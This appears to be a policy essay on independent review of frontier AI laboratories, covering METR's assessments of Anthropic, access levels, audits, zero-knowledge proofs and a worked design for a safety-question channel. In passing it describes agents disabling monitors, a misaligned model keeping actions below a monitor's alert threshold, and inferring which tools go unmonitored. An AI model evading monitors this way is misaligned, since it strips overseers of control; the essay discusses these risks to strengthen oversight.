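METR's companion review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a reader with the private version can catch. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

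The wording of the public sentence made an estimate very close to 2, with plenty of uncertainty on both sides, look like a comfortable margin. The sentence may still have been literally true, and nobody had to redact anything suspicious, so an outsider could not have spotted the problem.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed by the November assessment.

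### What readers can infer

A reader of the November assessment can be fairly confident that knowledgeable people saw a lot of internal evidence and that most of them thought Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. Anthropic also let them publicly criticize its August report, which it would presumably have preferred to avoid. The main finding is less clearly against Anthropic's interests, since rapid progress worries regulators but may please investors.

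Readers can't repeat the most important parts of the analysis or judge whether another team would have interpreted the evidence differently. Anthropic has said it broadly agrees with the conclusions, but it worked from the same data and has its own interests. A second outside team with the same access would be a better check.

A redaction summary also cannot cover evidence that METR never saw. If a laboratory declines to show a reviewer its worst incident, the reviewer can still truthfully write that no redacted information affected the conclusions. The reviewer should therefore publish a list of the requests the laboratory refused as well.

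Reassuring conclusions warrant more caution when companies can withdraw before publication. In the four-company assessment, any company could have done so silently, and METR would have treated it as never having taken part, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). Suppose 20 companies joined such a project, half of them had serious problems, and eight of those ten withdrew after reading their private reports. The public would see 12 companies, only two of them with serious problems, and might conclude that such problems were uncommon in the industry. The right to withdraw probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to join a new kind of assessment. It would be more harmful in a routine assessment, where the public might assume that a company missing from the list had not been assessed.

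### Goodwill, expertise and theft

A laboratory can withdraw from a review it volunteered for. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, after its chief executive called for stronger outside assessment in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

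OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the company provide the rest of the access he promised.

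A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR published a negative verdict on Anthropic in May and still got deeper access in August, which offers some reassurance. But this was one company's reaction while it was campaigning for outside assessment. A laboratory in financial trouble, or with a new chief executive, might react differently.

Money is less of a problem for METR than access. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised over six months in 2026. But METR acknowledges that companies give it access and free use of their models for its evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works at Anthropic's desks and on its computers will find it hard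 to be operationally independent.

There are also few people who can do this work. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks for one question at one laboratory. At that rate, covering four questions at five laboratories twice a year would take about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or roughly 24 people working full time. An accounting firm could hire that many people in a month, but it would struggle to find 24 who understand how laboratories train frontier models, do not work for one, and would not mind being barred from joining a competitor for a while. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun discussions with others including Hugging Face, which should help if the newcomers develop the same expertise.

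Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

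If a reviewer stores evidence from several laboratories, a thief could steal material from all of them at once. Keeping the evidence on each laboratory's own computers reduces this danger, but it lets the laboratory see what the reviewer opens and cut off access during a dispute. The reviewer could keep a separate record of its requests and conclusions that leaves out the laboratory's secrets, so that its work is not lost in a dispute.

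### Levels of access

Reviewers often say a company gave them "access" without explaining what they could do. In January 2026, Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed clearer terms for tests of dangerous capabilities. They separated access to the model, information about it and the time available, then defined three levels. The last column below applies their levels to the monitoring question.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What a reviewer could learn about a monitor |
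|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the replies | Minimal | Whether some attacks succeed |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see or change some of its inner workings | Substantial | Whether the attacks succeed because of a known gap |
| AL3 | White-box: examine the model fully | Comprehensive | Whether the model can evade the monitor in ways that its replies do not show |

More access makes a reviewer less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also gives thieves more to steal and takes up more of the laboratory's time. Charnock and his co-authors argue that technical protections and practices from other industries can manage most of these problems. They link the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate access" without defining it precisely.

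The levels would make a review much easier to interpret. If a company announced that outsiders had found no problem at AL1 over five days, readers would know that the reviewers had seen very little. But under the levels, access to the model and information about it increase together. In its November assessment, METR had far more information than most outside testers get but had no unreleased models to try. Companies should therefore report each kind of access separately, along with the time allowed.

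### Audits required by law

Illinois's duty to commission annual audits, which begins in 2028, means the laboratory can't decide whether a review happens or quietly withdraw after reading a bad draft. A legislature can also decide which records an auditor must see and require the auditor to tell the state about serious problems. It can punish a company that hides evidence, whereas METR can only describe the company's behaviour and refuse to work with it again.

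An audit may still reveal less than an invited review. Auditors normally compare what a company did with a standard, such as its own safety framework. If the framework requires staff to review monitoring alerts within a day, the auditor can check the timestamps. But if it doesn't require the monitor to catch anything, the company could pass with a monitor that catches almost nothing. METR's team could investigate a question that no law covered, and change direction when it found something surprising.

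Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Writing in a personal capacity, she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make standardised safety claims that someone could prove or disprove. A good result on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. She concludes that the evidence itself must be public, because researchers cannot develop safety standards from judgements that nobody else can examine.

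Six weeks later, her employer published the November assessment without most of its best evidence. That loss is greater in AI than it would be in accounting, for the reason she gave. When an auditor approves a company's accounts, readers know roughly which tests the auditor applied and what would count as a failure. METR was partly inventing its method as it went, so other researchers needed the evidence to find mistakes in the method as well as in the result.

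Still, auditors could establish some useful facts without a mature science of AI risk. They could count how often agents disabled a monitor, compare that count with the figure the company gave regulators, and check whether managers received the alerts. Lawmakers could require these checks now and leave judgements about catastrophic risk to researchers who publish as much of their reasoning as they can.

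### Proofs that keep the data hidden

Some researchers hope to replace part of this trust with mathematics. A laboratory could start with a cryptographic commitment, in which it runs a day's logs through a standard formula and publishes the resulting short code. Nobody can learn anything useful about the logs from the code, but changing even one letter of the logs would change the code. If the laboratory later shows the logs to a reviewer, the reviewer can confirm that nobody has edited them since that day.

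A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. In 2025 Google announced that it was adding such proofs to Google Wallet, so that people could prove to an app that they were over a certain age without disclosing their date of birth. A laboratory could use one to prove that its sealed logs contain exactly 14 entries marked "monitor disabled", without showing anyone the entries.

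Proofs about large AI models take a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang's 2024 system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove that a hidden model with 13 billion parameters had produced a particular output. At that speed, proving a million outputs would take one machine about 28 years. Newer methods may be faster, but for now it makes more sense to prove a few important facts than to prove everything a model does.

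Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to see into, then sign a statement identifying the program that ran. Apple uses a related approach for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has listed publicly and that outside researchers can inspect. A reviewer could use such a chip to test a laboratory's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the laboratory.

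The owner of the machine could still break its security. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD's secure systems, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a laboratory has when it tests its own model in its own building. An outside body would therefore have to host or guard the computer.

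Even a perfect proof covers only the data it is given. If an agent disabled the monitor and nothing recorded it, the logs will contain no entry, and the laboratory can honestly prove the wrong total. If the laboratory proves that its monitor caught 95% of a hidden set of test attacks, the attacks may all have been easy. A proof also can't show that the laboratory answered the right question. METR objected to Anthropic's August wording because it gave readers a misleading impression, but Anthropic could still have proved "less than 2" mathematically.

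These tools work best alongside a human reviewer, who can choose the test attacks, interview engineers about events that might be missing from the logs, and inspect some original records. Everyone else can then use the proof to check that the laboratory did not change the records or swap the model afterwards.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, 2025) makes a more political objection, arguing that companies promote protective technologies partly to influence the law. A company can present encryption or synthetic data as privacy protection while using it to move its data practices outside existing rules. The paper also argues that voluntary evaluations can steer regulators towards standards that the industry controls.

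A laboratory could follow this pattern by offering a regulator a proof that its incident count is correct and then arguing that an inspection is unnecessary. The regulator would accept the laboratory's definition of an incident and lose the chance to notice anything else. A company can also use an invited review, such as one by METR, to argue against compulsory reviews. Invited reviews do not always serve that purpose, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for legislation that includes outside testing.

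The objection concerns how companies use the tools more than whether the tools work. A company with selfish motives can still produce a valid proof, and the proof may protect its users' private conversations from an inspector who has no need to read them. A legislature could allow proofs for routine reporting while keeping the power to inspect the original records without warning. If a company supports the proofs only if the inspections stop, Yew and Judge's suspicion is probably right.

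## A worked design for a safety question channel

An outside reviewer occasionally examines a laboratory and chooses the questions. A researcher or journalist with a different question needs a channel that stays open all year, and whoever runs it has to decide which answers to make public.

The fifteen questions about internal use that Charnock and colleagues proposed are a good starting list. They fall into four categories. The paper also discusses which details could be public and which should go only to regulators or to trusted reviewers such as METR:

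| Category | Details for the public | Details for trusted reviewers or regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, and how internal models relate to public ones, after a short delay | The same relationships without the delay, and exact amounts of computing power |
| Usage | A general list of the tasks the models do | Which training pipelines they work on, and how much autonomy they have |
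| Safety mitigations | Methods of shaping a model's behaviour, and a general account of the safeguards | The design of particular classifiers and monitors |
| Governance | Rules and procedures in outline | Which employees can use the models, and details of audits |

For now, Charnock and colleagues let each laboratory decide exactly what to keep private. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a laboratory has its own reasons to withhold too much.

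*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier scheme in which the subject of the information determined who received it. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds and deploys its models, such as their architecture and upcoming training runs. Reports about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive them only if it contributed its own. A company could have its name removed from a damaging report before competitors saw it, while governments would get the full version.

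Rivals would therefore read one another's answers about monitoring. This could spread good methods, and the reciprocity rule would exclude a company that wanted to read others' answers without sharing its own. But the reports that Kolt and colleagues would share with other developers include the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. The narrower readership that Charnock and colleagues suggest seems safer for details that would help someone defeat a working safeguard.

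Who should read a disclosure can also depend on whom the company is guarding against. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends a public summary of the risk that models misbehave, and a confidential annex for regulators about precautions against malicious employees. An employee could use a detailed description of the access controls to get around them.

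Who should see an answer sometimes depends on what the answer is. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, normally favours naming the models tested, but makes an exception if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. The company could share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

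A laboratory could easily stretch that exception to cover any bad result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares its limits on redaction with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company could remove commercially sensitive or security-sensitive material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. A question channel needs the same limit.

### The design in outline

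The following design is an illustration, not a description of any laboratory's practice. Most of its parts have some precedent:

| Part | What happens | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A short form accepts a question without requiring a name | Laboratories' forms for reporting flaws, of which Anthropic's accepts anonymous reports |
| Classification | Staff sort the question by how sensitive the answer is | The industry's tiers for biological tests |
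| Answer | The laboratory publishes a reply, or shows the evidence to an outside reviewer who publishes a conclusion | METR's reviews |
| Appeal | An independent body reads what the laboratory withheld and can overrule it | Britain's information regulator and tribunals |
| Running total | Staff compare each new answer with everything already public on the topic | Limits on what statistical agencies reveal about individuals, though the match is loose |
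| Public statistics | The laboratory reports its refusals, delays and lost appeals | American agencies' annual freedom-of-information reports |

As with restricted reading, the laboratory would have to accept the appeal body's decisions in advance, by contract or because a law required it.

### When screening is worth the trouble

Screening means checking a request and refusing it if it looks harmful. Whether this is better than answering everyone depends on six quantities:

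- *q*, the share of requesters who would use the answer harmfully
- *d*, the share of those harmful requesters whom screening catches
- *f*, the share of legitimate requesters whom it wrongly refuses
- *B*, the value of answering a legitimate requester
- *H*, the harm done by answering a harmful one
- *c*, the cost of checking a request

If the laboratory answers everyone, the average request is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*. If it screens, the average is (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *q*(1 − *d*)*H* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that screening is better when:

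*qdH* > (1 − *q*)*fB* + *c*

The left side is the harm that screening prevents. The right side is the value lost through wrongful refusals, plus the cost of checking.

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of requesters are harmful, and that screening catches 80% of them but also refuses 20% of legitimate requesters. A good answer is worth 10 units, and each check takes 1 unit of effort. If a harmful answer does 100 units of damage, screening prevents 8 units of harm per request and loses 2.8 units through checks and refused legitimate requests, so the laboratory should screen. If a harmful answer does only 10 units of damage, screening prevents 0.8 units of harm for the same loss, so the laboratory should answer openly.

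Refusing everyone is worth 0, because it does no harm and no good. The average value of a request under each policy is:

| Harm of a bad answer | Answer everyone | Screen | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 400 | −31 | −1.8 | 0 |

With these numbers, answering openly is best when the harm is below 35, and screening is best when it is between 35 and 310. Above 310, even the few harmful requesters who pass the screening do too much damage, so the laboratory should refuse to answer requesters directly and let an outside reviewer examine the evidence.

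Even when screening is clearly worthwhile, most of the people it turns away may be honest. Out of 1,000 requesters in this example, the laboratory would correctly refuse 80 and wrongly refuse 180. About 69% of its refusals would be mistakes, which is a strong reason to offer an appeal.

The result also depends heavily on how common abuse is. If only 1% of requesters were harmful, screening would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded about 370. There is little evidence so far that requesters abuse AI laboratories' channels, so a laboratory should start with open answers for all but its most sensitive information.

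### What the rule leaves out

A rival whose blunt question fails can reword it or find a more respectable person to send it. If such tactics cut the share of harmful requesters caught from 80% to 30%, and the harm stayed at 100, screening would be worth −0.8 per request. That is barely better than answering everyone and worse than refusing everyone. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on last year's estimate of the share it catches.

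The harm of an answer is even harder to estimate, because it may depend on a very unlikely event. Nobody has the data to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack from a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the attack would do 100,000 units of damage, the average harm is 100 at the higher chance, and the laboratory should screen, but only 10 at the lower chance, and it should answer everyone.

The laboratory may also undervalue answers that mostly benefit other people. If it counted only a tenth of their value, it would calculate that checking was never worthwhile, and it would refuse everyone once the harm passed 9. An independent body should therefore set the values for each type of question, or at least approve them.

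Finally, the rule offers only a full answer or none, but a laboratory can often do better by removing the dangerous part of the answer. Suppose a less detailed answer is worth 8 instead of 10 but reduces the potential harm from 100 to 10. Giving it to everyone would be worth 6.2 per request, compared with 4.2 for screening people who want the full answer, and nobody would have to prove who they were.

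### A question about incident procedures

Suppose a student asks, without giving a name, what happens after an employee reports that an agent has disabled its monitor, and who has the authority to shut the agent down. The form gives the student a reference number and a date by which the laboratory will reply.

Staff classify this as a governance question whose answer anyone can safely read, so they skip the identity and purpose checks. There is precedent for publishing such an answer. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has described the roles of its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams and published its policy on how employees can raise concerns.

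The laboratory replies within ten working days and posts the question and answer on a public page. If it writes only that it takes every incident seriously, the student can appeal on the ground that it has not answered the question. The appeal body can settle this quickly by comparing the reply with the question, without seeing anything confidential.

### A question about monitoring thresholds

A researcher asks how suspicious an agent's behaviour must be before the monitor alerts a person, and how many test attacks the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor scores each action from 0 to 100 and sends an alert at 70. An attacker who knew this could try to keep every action below 70. A misaligned model that read the answer could do the same. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider that possibility when they redact public reports.

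Staff can answer part of the question by publishing how the company chose the threshold, how quickly people review alerts, and that the monitor missed between a quarter and a half of the attacks in its latest test. They withhold the threshold itself and the kinds of attack that succeeded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants made a similar distinction. They suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its exact values, which may be more sensitive.

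Staff also record why they withheld each detail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its four levels of disclosure, which range from full publication to much more restricted access. The reply should also include a redaction summary, as METR's reports do.

The researcher appeals, arguing that "between a quarter and a half" is too vague. The appeal body reads the full results in confidence. It lets the laboratory keep the threshold secret but orders it to publish the exact miss rate, because the rate does not reveal how to get past the monitor. It also sets a date to reconsider whether the threshold should stay secret, by which time the laboratory expects to have replaced the monitor.

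The laboratory might refuse to show its results to anyone, even the appeal body. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, suggest a useful penalty. Authors submitting papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would choose whether to publish their evidence, submit it for confidential review or restrict it so that nobody else could check it. Those who restricted it could describe their work but could not use the hidden evidence to claim that a model's safeguards were adequate. Reviewers would check the choice, since authors might otherwise exaggerate how sensitive their evidence was.

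Under the same rule, a laboratory that kept its test results from every outsider could still say it had a monitor, but it could not cite those results as proof that the monitor worked. The rule gives a laboratory with good results a reason to show them to an outsider.

### A hundred near-identical questions

One night, a hundred messages arrive from different addresses, each with a slightly different wording of the same question: how often did agents disable a monitor last year? At two hours per message, staff would need 200 hours to handle them all.

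Software groups the messages, and an employee reads them to check for real differences. Ninety-seven are requests for the same total, so they get the same answer. The other three are about how many of the failures went unnoticed for more than a week, so they get a separate answer. Anyone who thinks the shared answer missed their point can say so in a sentence, which a person must read.

The laboratory does not have to decide whether the senders are harassers, campaigners or a class of students using the same AI assistant. It therefore needs to apply a test for vexatious requests only if someone keeps sending questions it has already answered. Even then, it would need the appeal body's permission before delaying that person's messages, and it would still have to read any new report of danger.

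If the laboratory gives an approximate figure, it must give everyone the same one. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that someone who repeats a question often enough can average away random errors in the answers. If each of a hundred replies contained an independent error of about 5, their average would typically be wrong by only 0.5.

### When harmless answers combine

Now suppose each of the hundred messages is a question about whether the monitor covers a different internal tool. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a single "yes", but could learn from all hundred answers which of those tools an agent could use without being watched.

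Two counts can be enough to reveal a fact about a single person or system. *Formal approaches to information hiding* gives the example of asking how many people in a database have a disease, then how many people not named X have it. The difference reveals whether X has the disease. Someone could similarly ask a laboratory how many of its tools have live monitoring, then how many tools other than the training system have it. If the answer is 40 both times, the training system has no live monitoring.

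The laboratory has to refuse every question about individual tools, whatever the true answer, and publish an overall figure instead. If it confirms that covered tools are covered and declines to discuss the others, each refusal reveals a gap.

Staff would also keep a record of what the laboratory has disclosed on each sensitive topic. Before answering a new question about monitoring, they would check what a reader could work out by combining the answer with earlier replies, the published safety framework, system cards and reviewers' reports. They should keep these records by topic rather than by requester, because a rival can ask under several names and read the answers given to other people.

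Statistical agencies have the most experience with this problem. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance*, the main publications from the 2010 census contained about 25 statistics for every person counted. Researchers at the Bureau later argued that someone could use the published tables to reconstruct the underlying records, then match them to names in another database. They estimated this would identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

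The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, which adds calibrated random errors to published figures. An agency using this method sets a "privacy-loss budget" that limits how much all of its answers together can reveal about any one person. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* explains that spreading the budget over many answers can make each one less accurate.

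A laboratory could use this method for some counts, but it has no comparable formula for a written description of a monitor. Someone has to judge what the disclosed details reveal together, and experts can disagree even about numbers. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that the published tables are consistent with practically infinitely many reconstructions, which would attach different names to the same records.

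The Census Bureau let the editors and referees of journals that considered *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) verify the calculations made with confidential data. An appeal body could check a laboratory's claim about combined answers in the same way.

It would need to, because governments have found this kind of claim convenient. American lawyers call the claim the mosaic theory. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982) summarises a 1982 case in which an appeals court let the Army withhold ratings of its major combat units because together they could reveal the country's overall military capability. The court said judges should give such official statements about classified information "the utmost deference".

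The legal scholar David Pozen considers the mosaic theory basically valid but argues that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can disprove, according to the abstract in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. He told WNYC Studios that the theory can appeal to agencies that know their case for secrecy is weak, and confirmed that people challenging it in freedom-of-information cases had won only once.

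A laboratory that makes this argument should have to show the appeal body which earlier answers it is worried about and what a reader could infer from them. Saying "this might help someone when combined with other information" would not be enough, since that is true of nearly everything.

If the limit on disclosure were fixed, a harasser could use it up with trivial questions in January, and the laboratory could then refuse a serious one in June. The running total should therefore prompt a review and never an automatic refusal. If a new question matters more than the earlier ones, the appeal body could allow the extra risk or send an outside reviewer to examine the evidence.

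### How outsiders could spot abuse by the laboratory

A laboratory could follow every step of this design and still use it to avoid scrutiny. That would be easier to detect if the laboratory published how often it refuses to answer and on what grounds, how long it takes to reply, and how often it loses on appeal. American agencies already publish similar information in their annual freedom-of-information reports.

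The laboratory should choose its grounds for refusal from a fixed list. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) helps American agencies with their reports by listing the secrecy laws that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding records. A similar list would let outsiders notice if a laboratory's security refusals doubled in the month after an embarrassing incident. The laboratory should count partial answers separately, because otherwise it could send one useless sentence and record the question as answered.

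An average response time can hide long delays on the questions that matter most. If a laboratory answers 90 easy questions in two days each and ten awkward ones in 100 days each, its average is just under 12 days and its median is two. The laboratory should also publish the response time for the slowest tenth of questions, and it should include unanswered questions in its figures so that it can't improve them by never answering the hardest ones.

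The deadlines need to be specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" about important decisions. Because a promise to answer "as appropriate" would be impossible to break, a company should commit to a fixed period, such as ten working days, so that anyone can check whether it answered on time.

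Successful appeals are the most direct evidence of wrongful refusal, but few people will bother to appeal. Suppose a laboratory refuses 100 questions, ten people appeal and six win. The laboratory could truthfully say that the appeal body had overturned only 6% of its refusals. The appeal body could also review a random sample of 30 of the other 90 refusals. If it found six wrong, it would estimate that 18 of the 90 were wrong, for a total of about 24 wrongful refusals. A sample of 30 leaves a wide margin of error, but using it is much better than assuming that every unappealed refusal was correct.

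The appeal body could also test the screening by sending questions to the laboratory under invented names, much as James Pavur tested companies' identity checks. Some would be ordinary questions, supposedly from people without impressive credentials, and others would be polite attempts to extract a protected detail. This would give outsiders estimates of *f* and *d* that did not come from the laboratory.
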